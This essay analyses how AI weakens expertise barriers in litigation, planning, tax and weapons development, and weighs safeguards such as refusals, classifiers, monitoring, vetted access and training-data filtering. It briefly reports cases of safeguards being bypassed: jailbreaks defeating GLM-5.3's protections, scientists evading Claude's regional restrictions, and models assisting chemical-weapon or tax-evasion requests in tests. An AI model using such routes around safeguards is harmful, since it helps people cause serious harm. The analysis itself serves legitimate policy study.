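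New employment laws had also widened the commission's powers, but Hatcher points out that the growth came from traditional claims such as unfair dismissal (HFW, *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*). The commission's early research found that between 40% and 50% of applicants in dismissal cases had used AI (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026, *Drowning in dismissal claims*). If 53,000 applications arrive instead of 30,000, about 43% are additional. AI could explain all of these only if nearly everyone who used it would not otherwise have applied. That seems unlikely, so AI probably explains much of the increase but not all of it. The commission now requires people to disclose and check their use of AI (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026, *Mopping up AI Slop*).

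Evidence from British planning authorities is patchier. One AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester, according to The MJ, a magazine for local government. The Planning Advisory Service has heard from English councils that AI-generated comments are increasing (*Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*), but it gives no national count. The RTPI, the planners' professional body, notes that officials must consider even poor submissions, including those that cite policies or court cases an AI has invented.

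In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), Lovén offers an explanation for why such filings cause so much trouble. Institutions used to rely on competent-looking work as a sign of competence. AI has made such work easy to produce, but checking it still takes an expert's time. An official could once dismiss a confused handwritten letter in a minute, but may need an hour to discover that a polished ten-page objection has no legal basis.

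### Where the evidence is thin

None of these counts measures evasion, because a person who sues an employer or objects to a building is using the rules, even if the claim is hopeless. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of federal tax lawsuits filed without a lawyer rose by 4.67 percentage points, but people who take a tax dispute to court are not hiding from the authorities. The public evidence on tax evasion consists mainly of experiments, such as the tax game in which GPT-4 carried out most instructions to declare no income, and there is no reliable count of real cases. The Moscow procurement manager in Anthropic's report did use AI to get round trade controls, but one case doesn't show how common this is.

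Successful evasion is hidden, so it could be growing unnoticed. But there is good reason to doubt that AI has changed it much, because the simplest forms, such as not reporting cash income, never took any expertise. The IRS estimates that the US tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time, is over $600 billion a year. Blair-Stanek and colleagues cite this estimate as the cost of tax-minimisation schemes, but it also includes people who merely leave income off their returns or don't pay their bills. AI can add little to evasion of that kind, though it could help with false paperwork for more elaborate schemes.

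### Rights that people couldn't afford to use

The shortage of lawyers also kept ordinary people from using rights they had. A worker whose employer owed her $4,000 could not sensibly pay a lawyer $10,000 to recover it. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), written by someone who worked at a Minneapolis law firm that defended such cases, describes self-representation as a necessity for people who can't get a lawyer. AI and templates can get them a hearing when a court would otherwise dismiss their case outright.

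Zhang and colleagues' model shows who is affected. People file alone when the value of their claim, *v*, lies in the range

*e / s ≤ v ≤ (c − e) / (l − s)*

where *e* is the cost of the effort, *s* the chance of success alone, *c* the price of a lawyer and *l* the chance of success with one. Those with smaller claims give up, and those with larger claims hire a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while filing alone takes $3,000 worth of effort and succeeds 20% of the time. Only people with claims between $15,000 and $17,500 will file alone. If AI reduces the effort to $600 without changing the odds, the range becomes $3,000 to $23,500. Most of the people this adds would previously have given up. But those with claims above $17,500 would have hired a lawyer, and now save the fee in exchange for a much lower chance of winning.

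The available figures suggest that most of the new litigants would otherwise have stayed out of court. Cases filed by lawyers have not clearly declined, and in 2025 household spending on legal services was 12% above its pre-2020 trend. Complaints with signs of AI drafting were also more likely to come from first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants can't account for them. Not all of the new litigants are poor. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes a software engineering manager at Google, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, calling AI "a game changer".

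Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints flagged for AI, compared with 53.6% of similar complaints that weren't flagged, and that the flagged complaints were no more likely to win. AI may have encouraged people with weaker claims to sue, or it may have written worse complaints. About 39% of the flagged cases still avoided dismissal, and some of those plaintiffs would not have sued without AI. But defendants have to pay to answer the hopeless cases, and people with good claims have to wait while courts deal with them.

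In planning, expert help for one person can harm another. An AI service called Objector charges £45 to find grounds for opposing a development. Its co-founder argues that this "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford a planning consultant, according to *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* in The Negotiator. She has a commercial interest in this argument, but developers have always been able to pay for experts. However, the people who might have lived in the new homes usually don't know it yet and are unlikely to pay for help supporting the development.

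The argument from fairness also applies to taxes. When only the rich could afford to use a loophole, a government could tolerate it for years while everyone else made up the lost revenue. If millions of people can use the same loophole, the government will soon have to close it for everyone, including the rich.

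## Dangerous chemistry and biology

A chemical or biological weapon has to be physically made, whereas a tax scheme is mostly paperwork, so describing it well is much of the job. Much of the science behind these weapons has been public for decades, yet private groups have rarely killed anyone with them. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts only two known attempts outside governments to make and release an airborne biological weapon: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's in the 1990s and the American anthrax letters of 2001.

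*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that in the years after Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. In 2008 a US commission predicted an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one. No mass-casualty biological attack followed these predictions. Adalja (2015) writes in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that he had explained the reasoning behind such predictions in many lectures. Experiments were becoming simpler and the organisms were easy to find in nature, though he used to add that the work also took a lot of tacit knowledge.

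Years without an attack don't rule out a substantial risk. If the chance of an attack had been 11% every year, there would have been about a 5% chance of no attack in 25 years (0.89²⁵). But the forecasters probably overestimated how much simpler techniques would help people who had never used them.

### Knowledge that stays with people

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of weapons designers. They concluded that designers relied heavily on tacit knowledge, and that if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Later generations would still have the documents but would have to work out much of the rest again.

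In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi count only five countries that followed the United States in mastering the bomb within fifty years of Hiroshima. Others built a bomb but held back from testing it. A lack of skill can't explain all of this. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists some of what a country needs: nuclear material, several kinds of specialist, a lot of money, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project.

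In the Nth Country Experiment, three physicists designed a workable weapon from published literature. This shows that well-trained readers can work out a design, but not how much practice they would have needed to turn it into a weapon. The result is therefore compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, although it seems to contradict it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", according to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. The words in brackets matter for AI because a model might piece together what nobody has bothered to write down from thousands of accounts of similar problems and explain it to a beginner, but a better explanation won't help with knowledge that words can't convey.

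Making biological weapons also depends on how well people work together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, examined past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that gathering the necessary information and experts did not guarantee success. Her later book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws on long interviews with former weapons scientists from both countries. She found that the programmes rarely achieved the expected results, however much their sponsors spent. Reviewers in ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3* noted that she used business-school case studies and anthropology as well as the literature on weapons. These sources suit the subject because many of the difficulties she describes would be familiar to any manager of a research laboratory.

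The main obstacle to gaining expertise in biological weapons is that scientists have to learn from one another. According to George Mason University (2024), even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into expertise in weapons. Secrecy presumably makes it harder for scientists to learn from their colleagues. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, recalled after defecting that some of its scientists learned the true purpose of their work only after promotion to an inner circle. People who don't know what their colleagues are trying to make can't give them much useful advice. A state with thousands of researchers can cope with this more easily than a small group can.

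*Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Pandora Report, 2016) reviews a book and credits it with dispelling the popular belief that governments and terrorists can easily develop bioweapons and inevitably will. However, much of the book's evidence comes from states, which usually want reliable weapons they can produce in quantity, and a terrorist might settle for much less. The best evidence about what a private group can do comes from Aum Shinrikyo.

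### What Aum Shinrikyo's money bought

For years, outsiders knew mainly about Aum's chemical attacks, because the Japanese authorities took less interest in a biological programme that appeared to have hurt nobody. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) filled much of the gap, drawing on interviews and letters exchanged with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises the results.

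Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on its chemical and biological programmes. The head of the biological work had studied for a doctorate in a related field, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Few private groups have devoted as much money, staff and time to such programmes.

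Between 1990 and 1993 the cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried to kill people with biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, it harmed no one, and the authorities did not notice its first attempts. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, pointed out that Aum failed despite its resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation.

The chemical programme did kill people. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) counts ten chemical attacks by Aum between 1990 and 1995. Two of them, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

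Aum ran both programmes, so differences in wealth, leadership or policing can't easily explain why only one of them killed anybody. Danzig's explanation was that working with living organisms takes a feel that comes only from practice, whereas a properly trained chemist can follow written instructions. Staffing also differed, since the head of the biological programme had trained in a different branch of biology from the one the work required.

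Aum was rich, but its secrecy made its money less useful. Hiring a suitable outsider would have risked exposure. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, while ordinary members helped, often without knowing what they were helping with. The leaders also avoided ordering some of what they needed from legitimate suppliers, apparently because they feared that the police could trace the orders after an attack.

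The people in charge of the cult's projects exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he can't have had a reliable idea of what was working. The cult was also easily frightened. When police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in the autumn of 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police didn't know about them. It did not seriously resume the biological work until 1992. Danzig's team described the police pursuit of Aum as "remarkably lax", yet occasional police action made the cult shelve its programmes several times.

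After the failures, Asahara decided that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the US government did this deliberately, but agrees that such attacks are harder than people often suggest. Even the successful chemical attacks killed far fewer people than their planners presumably hoped. Much smaller groups killed about twelve times as many people with conventional explosives in the Madrid and London bombings.

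Bleek also finds reasons for concern. Aum failed as much because of bungling as because the task was difficult, and a more competent group might avoid its mistakes. The cult also kept trying after each failure. Aum is a single, very strange case, and researchers still don't understand parts of it. It can show that money, some training and several years were not enough for one group, but not how often they would be enough for others.

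### What drug cartels pay for a chemist

The illegal drug trade offers more evidence about skill, because producers hire openly enough for reporters to learn what they pay. The New York Times' *Mexican cartels lure chemistry students to make fentanyl* (2024) draws on interviews with 13 people who worked for the Sinaloa cartel, including three chemistry students and a recruiter.

When the cartel began to mass-produce the opioid fentanyl about a decade earlier, it relied on uneducated workers from the countryside who followed written recipes. This worked as long as the cartel could import the main ingredients. Then China and Mexico restricted the trade and the pandemic disrupted supplies, so the cartel decided to make the ingredients itself, which is much harder and required people who understood chemistry.

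A cartel recruiter disguised as a janitor offered one second-year student $800 upfront and $800 a month, twice the average pay of a chemist in a legal job in Mexico. The cartel might also pay a promising student's tuition. Before approaching candidates, it asked their friends, family and even football teammates about them. The recruiter interviewed by the reporters said that some students were lazy, some weren't bright and some talked too much. After months of searching, he had found only three who were suitable.

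The cartel was therefore willing to pay a trained person at least double the normal wage. Part of that pay compensates for danger, since the workers risk poisoning, explosions and bosses who may kill them for a mistake. The recruiter's complaint also suggests that a count of chemistry students would badly overestimate the supply of recruits, because he needed people who were competent, willing and discreet. If a tenth of students meet each requirement, and the requirements are unrelated, only one student in 1,000 meets all three.

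Willingness to do the work depended partly on money. The second-year student had chosen chemistry because his father had cancer and he hoped to help find a cure. Making something that would kill large numbers of people sickened him, but his family couldn't afford his father's treatment, so he took the job for $800 a month. One student's case can't settle whether scientific training teaches people to refuse harmful work.

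According to the recruiter, the students had made the cartel's fentanyl stronger. None of them had managed to produce the ingredients. The second-year student worked with three classmates and three older men who had no training in chemistry, and when he arrived nobody could tell him how to do the work. His superiors said he was studying so that he could work it out. Danzig's remark about trained chemists and written instructions may be true of someone with enough training and good instructions, but these students had neither.

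Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, rejected the story, saying that her government had no evidence of such recruitment and that it sounded more like fiction than fact (Buttermann, 2024, *Mexico's Sheinbaum denies NYT claims of chemistry students lured into fentanyl production*). But US Embassy officials gave The New York Times accounts that matched those of the people it interviewed, and a leaked Mexican intelligence assessment from 2020 had found that the cartel appeared to be recruiting chemistry professors. The recruitment probably happens, though nobody knows on what scale.

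The case also shows how one barrier can strengthen another. When the ingredients were easy to buy, anyone with a recipe could do the work, so a shortage of chemists hardly mattered. Once governments restricted the ingredients, the shortage became a serious obstacle. An AI model might help the cartel overcome it by taking the place of the experienced teacher its students lacked.

### Designing chemicals and making them

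The best-known demonstration of AI's dangers in chemistry dates from 2022, before ChatGPT. Fabio Urbina and colleagues had a commercial drug-discovery model propose harmful molecules instead of medicines. It generated tens of thousands that it predicted would be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons, as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Its publisher, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), oversees the international treaty that bans such weapons.

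The model only designed molecules and predicted their toxicity, and turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take much more work. A shortage of designs had not been holding attackers back either, since Aum killed people with a nerve agent that governments had known about for decades. But the study did show that a model could do some work that had previously required a specialist, and do it for a very large number of molecules at once.

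A group of scientific advisers writes in the OPCW report that making chemical weapons illegally has historically taken extensive tacit knowledge, built up by solving problems in the laboratory, as well as materials, equipment and suppliers. AI can now help people plan how to make a chemical, which lowers the technical barrier and saves time. The advisers warn that someone with too little expertise might trust a model's output and cause harm by accident. They also recommend using AI defensively, to identify dangerous chemicals before anyone misuses them.

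The advisers pay particular attention to automated laboratories. In a *cloud laboratory*, customers send instructions over the internet and the company's machines carry out the experiment. A RAND study identified 15 organisations that offered this. Other laboratories also let AI choose the next experiment. Automation matters because it could replace manual skill, which advice alone can't do.

But most automated laboratories still belong to advanced research institutions, and the advisers think that concerns about cost, intellectual property and security make the future of these laboratories hard to predict. Customers of a cloud laboratory also have to send their work to a company that could examine the order and refuse it. Someone who wants to hide their work may therefore run a greater risk by using a cloud laboratory than by working privately with a chatbot's help.

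The OPCW's advisers reviewed the scientific literature and heard from invited experts, but did not run a trial. Their conclusions about misuse mostly describe what AI "could" or "may" do, and they don't estimate how many more people could make a chemical weapon with its help. Their report is therefore good evidence that specialists think the expertise barrier is weakening, but it doesn't show by how much.

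In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had, in some tests, knowingly given small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*. These tests show that a model, like a human chemist, may fail to refuse, but not that its help would have been useful.

### Scientists who used Claude

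Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries involved.

In the first case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application for *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. The work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. Claude later helped edit material from the same line of research, which suggested that the scientists had gone beyond writing proposals.

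In the second case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to some of its weakest ones, whose help Anthropic judged to be limited and mostly clerical. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the main hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan.

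The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can be developed into medicines as well as poisons. Both projects had state support and aimed mainly to develop treatments. The safeguards mostly didn't block this work because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known biological weapons, whereas these researchers were studying new substances that might become useful drugs.

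News reports emphasised the users' profession. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) was fairly close to Anthropic's account. Campbell's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (2026), went further than the company by leaving out the uncertainty about what the research was for. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026), Ortutay wrote of "bad actors", although Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm. In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Gounder described the work more carefully as research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, but was still "very, very worried".

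All these users were scientists, which complicates the common fear that AI will mainly help novices. They had laboratories and years of training, so they needed little basic instruction and used Claude as they would a well-read colleague or a fast assistant. For them AI made skilled work faster, much as it did for the Chinese weapons institutes. The time saved may be small. If a scientist normally spends four weeks on an application and then three years on the project, cutting the writing to an hour shortens the total by less than 3%. The help would matter more if the application won money for work that would otherwise not have happened.

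But the cases are poor evidence that novices aren't trying. Anthropic's safeguards are aimed mainly at novices and probably block many of their requests, and the company selected its most notable cases to publish. All five also involved people who got around its regional restrictions, so they aren't a representative sample of biologists. When Anthropic examined 30 days of use by institutions linked to hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

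Anthropic said its 2025 models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models, though it doesn't regard the cases as a sign that Claude is about to cause a biological attack.

### Can advice replace practice?

Amodei fears that AI can coach people through practical work, much as tech support does. Models already outscore expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge includes knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. If much tacit knowledge is of this kind, coaching should convey a good deal of it.

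Ben Ouagrham-Gormley took the opposite view in January 2024, arguing that AI does not overcome the knowledge barrier because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. That has often been true of laboratory technology, but the argument is less convincing now because an AI agent can operate some of the new tools and help fix what goes wrong. Her point about organisations holds up better, because a chatbot can explain a technique to every member of a team but can't make them trust one another or tell their leader the truth.

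A current AI model might have made up for Aum's biologist having trained in the wrong field, and the cult could have consulted it without recruiting an outsider. The model would have done little to ease the leaders' fear of the police or their reluctance to deal with legitimate suppliers. Asahara's subordinates, who hid their own failures, could also have ignored the model's warnings.

Bleek thinks several other problems would have stopped Aum even if it had overcome the one that probably defeated it. In an invented example, a group that must overcome five obstacles, with a 30% chance of overcoming each, would succeed about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If AI raised the group's chances to 80% on two of them, it would succeed about 1.7% of the time, which is seven times as often, but it would still fail more than 98% of the time. AI coaching could therefore make a successful attack much more likely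 even if the difficulty of hands-on work and of getting materials still stopped nearly every attempt.

For complete novices, the second view currently has better support. In the largest laboratory trial, hardly anyone completed the core tasks, with or without AI, even though the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to hide their work. The trial used models from 2025, and newer models no longer make some of the mistakes those models made, so the result may not last.

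Partly trained people are a greater concern than novices. Aum's biologist, the cartel's students and the scientists in Anthropic's cases all had some laboratory experience, and at least the first two lacked something specific that a knowledgeable colleague might have supplied. Such people are much rarer, but each has fewer obstacles left. Researchers have hardly tested how much AI helps them. In a trial, biologists could do harmless work outside their own speciality, half of them with a current model and half with only the internet.

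## Choosing a replacement, and barriers built into AI services

Once it is clear that AI has weakened an expertise barrier, somebody has to decide whether to replace it and with what. Sometimes it should not be replaced. The shortage of lawyers kept hopeless claims out of court, but it also kept out good ones, and Surden warned against simply rebuilding a barrier that had stopped both harmful and harmless conduct.

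### Matching the measure to the lost protection

Scarcity protected people in five ways, and each calls for a different replacement.

| How scarcity protected people | What an AI developer can do | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Few people had the skill | Leave dangerous material out of training | Control materials and equipment |
| Long training filtered out some people | Reserve some abilities for verified professionals | License the activity |
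| Asking for help exposed plans | Watch for suspicious use and report it | Have suppliers report suspicious orders |
| Experts' time was expensive | Charge for heavy use or limit it | Charge fees or deposits |
| Experts could refuse | Train models to refuse, and block dangerous answers | Give banks and other gatekeepers a duty to refuse |

Even a strict measure can restore a protection that does little against the harm in question. In the earlier example of getting into bank accounts with a dog's name, cheap software left the attacker a profit of 40 cents per target. A charge of $1 per attempt would turn that into a loss of 60 cents. The same charge wouldn't deter someone planning a mass murder, who needs only a few good answers and would pay almost anything for them. A refusal or a report to the police matters more in that case. But refusals do little against romance fraud, because a model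 can rarely distinguish a swindler's affectionate message from anyone else's.

The choice among the measures that fit depends on four things. *Precision* is how much misuse a measure stops compared with how much honest use it obstructs. *Burden on honest users* includes their time, privacy and money. *Speed* matters because models improve within months, while a new law may take years. *Resistance to bypass* is how hard the measure is to get around. A measure that works only because few people know how to get around it is another expertise barrier, which AI may also remove.

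Mowshowitz thinks friction is bad by default, so anyone who adds it should destroy as little value as possible. He usually prefers charges to delays, because somebody else receives the money, while the time is wasted. For example, a tribunal that wants fewer hopeless claims could demand ten hours of paperwork, or a $100 deposit that it keeps only if the claim is hopeless. The paperwork would take 10,000 honest applicants 100,000 hours, and it would no longer deter people who let a chatbot do it. The deposit would cost honest applicants very little in the end, although some couldn't spare $100 even for a few months. Mowshowitz accepts that charging is sometimes impractical or socially unacceptable.

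He also compares the friction on a harmful act with that on its honest alternatives. Friction is misplaced if a hospital's security staff wait weeks for permission to use one model while criminals download another in an afternoon.

Friction can limit an activity without banning it. Far more Americans began betting on sports once they could do it through heavily advertised phone apps. Mowshowitz would still allow the bets, but only at physical venues. He puts terrorism and nuclear weapons in a different category, where society does everything it can to stop people. He also warns that when wrongdoing gets easier, people often adapt slowly at first and then quickly, so a year without much harm after a barrier is removed is weak evidence that the barrier didn't matter.

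### When to restrict what AI can do

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) favour restricting an AI capability when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to do it. Restrictions can change what a model can do or limit who may use it. Anderljung and Hazell consider them blunt because a developer sees a request without its context. Someone who asks how to break into a network may be a criminal or a consultant hired by the network's owner. Measures that act later, such as removing harmful content or prosecuting the person responsible, can take more of the facts into account.

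Biological weapons clearly meet the first two conditions. Tax advice probably fails the first, since a government that discovers a loophole can close it. Phishing does not clearly meet the third, because a fraudulent email can look just like a marketing email. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them.

Their test also has a numerical form, which compares the harm a measure prevents with the benefits it destroys:

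*(M × h) / (U × b) × (t / f) × (e₁ / e₂)*

*M* is the number of misuses and *h* their average harm. *U* is the number of honest uses and *b* their average benefit. The measure catches a share *t* of the misuses and, by mistake, a share *f* of the honest uses. Catching a misuse removes a share *e₁* of its harm, and catching an honest use removes a share *e₂* of its benefit. A result above 1 means that the harm prevented is greater than the benefit lost, leaving aside the cost of running the measure.

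Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives a million biology questions a month, each from a different person and worth $1 on average. Ten come from people planning harm, and the expected damage from each is $10,000. The service then does ten times as much good as harm. A filter that blocks nine of the ten dangerous questions and 1% of the honest ones prevents $90,000 of damage and destroys $10,000 of benefit, so the ratio of damage prevented to benefit lost is 9. A cruder filter that blocks the same nine dangerous questions but 20% of the honest ones destroys $200,000 of benefit, and the ratio falls to 0.45.

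The test's main weakness is that *h*, the expected damage, is hard to estimate for a harm that has hardly ever happened. Reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of a thousand, which would outweigh any difference between two filters. The calculation is more useful for comparing measures against the same harm, because *h* is then the same for each.

### Refusals and classifiers

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is the closest substitute for a human expert who refuses to help. Amodei concedes that determined users can get past any model's refusals. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has therefore also used *classifiers*, separate systems that detect and block answers related to biological weapons. He describes them as highly robust, even against sophisticated attacks.

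On some of Anthropic's models, the classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of *inference* (running the model for users). Suppose a company charges $1 for work that costs it 60 cents to run, including three cents for classifiers. Dropping them would raise its profit from 40 cents to 43, or by 7.5%. Amodei worries that companies will drop their classifiers to save this money, because each keeps all of its savings but bears only part of the risk. Some developers have never used classifiers, and when he wrote in January 2026, nothing required the others to keep theirs.

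Safeguards vary widely in quality. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examined GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In simulated tests, simple techniques defeated its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of them worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they chose the techniques, so their result is better evidence that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak than that Claude's are strong. Government testers also found that the safeguards on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

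Filters also block harmless requests. Anderljung and Hazell note that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Developers can reduce this problem by making a filter narrower, but it will then miss more harmful requests. Anthropic's narrow biological safeguards interfered less with ordinary biologists' work, but they missed most of the toxin research described earlier.

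### Monitoring and reporting users

A developer that keeps records can look for suspicious patterns across a month of requests from the same account, even if each request looks innocent on its own. It can then restrict the account, ban it or tell the authorities. This restores some of the risk that plotters used to run when they asked other people for help. In the earlier example, a plotter who needed ten outsiders had about a 65% chance of exposure. If AI replaces all ten, the developer would have to recognise and report about two-thirds of such plots to restore the same risk.

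Reporting people to the police requires much more precision than blocking answers, because a police visit harms an honest person far more than losing an answer worth about $1. The better filter in the biology example flags nine people who are planning harm and about 10,000 who aren't. Even if human reviewers then cleared 99.9% of the honest people and none of the plotters, the company would still report about ten innocent people along with the nine plotters.

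Monitoring also reduces every user's privacy, including that of people who ask about an illness or a legal problem, but it has advantages that refusals lack. Anderljung and Hazell point out that records can help the police find a culprit afterwards, and that the fear of being traced may deter others. They add that monitoring often works best when its details stay secret, just as drivers slow down only near speed cameras if they know where the cameras are. A ban alone achieves less, and one didn't stop the surveillance platform in Mali.

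### Access for verified professionals

Developers can also reserve their models' most dangerous abilities for people they have vetted. This vetting replaces the years of training that used to separate experts from everyone else. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

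*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now both make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A developer that knows who its users are has less need to refuse their requests. In June 2026 OpenAI made its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

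Z.ai restricted access to GLM-5.3 only temporarily. It held back the model's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls and let selected security partners use the model under controlled conditions (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It then published the weights for everyone.

Registration is easier for large organisations with a security department than for a small hospital with one technician, or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program in the evenings. Such people look after much of the neglected equipment that a shortage of attackers used to protect. The Chinese developer Moonshot argues that open-weight models help in such cases because they let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

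Checking credentials also reveals little about intentions. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who was probably behind the anthrax letters, would have passed any test of professional standing. A check must also cover the person using the model. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, the scientists got round the company's regional restrictions by using a shared platform.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

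*Data filtering* removes material containing dangerous knowledge before training, so the model never learns it. Refusals, monitoring and identity checks all leave that knowledge in the model. Unlike a classifier on the developer's computers, filtering still protects against misuse when other people run the model on their own computers.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering by training language models from scratch. A program first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology, and about 92% of documents passed. A small AI model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then check the rest and decide which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the main training data.

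The researchers then tested the models with harmless questions that indicate knowledge of the dangerous topics. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. In subjects other than biology, they did as well as an unfiltered model. They still lacked most of the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing topics, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood.

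These models were tiny by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to help someone in a laboratory. None of the safeguards withstood every attack, and a filtered model could still use dangerous information in a document someone gave it. O'Brien and colleagues think this adds little danger when people could look up the same information without a model. That may be true for experts, but a novice may not understand a scientific paper, and models are good at explaining them.

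Filtering also withholds knowledge from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. For models that a company runs itself, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the removed material in a separate database that the model can consult only when working for trusted users.

Hacking skill seems harder to filter out of a model than biology knowledge. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026). On the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, a version trained without this filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous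 model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over Kimi K3.

This fits Schneier's argument that nobody can teach a model to find and repair security flaws without also teaching it to exploit them, just as doctors can't learn to treat poisoning without learning about poisons. Kimi K3.1 Pro remained an excellent programmer, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and much of its hacking ability probably came from its programming skill. The *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that the argument is weaker for biology, where most users never need the specialised facts. The comparison is rough, though, because one test measured factual knowledge and the other measured finished work.

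Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the cuts unusually frank for a product launch. The company wanted only to avoid releasing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what already existed. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The unfiltered Kimi would have beaten that score and the released one fell short of it, so the cuts took little away from an attacker who could already use DeepSeek's model.

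### The open-weight objection

Schneier expects all these measures to fail in the end. He predicts that people will pass around open-weight models, as script kiddies once did with hacking tools, and that those models won't have guardrails or a way to report malicious users. He thinks having AI services report such users could gain "a few months at best". A similar article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on securing their systems.

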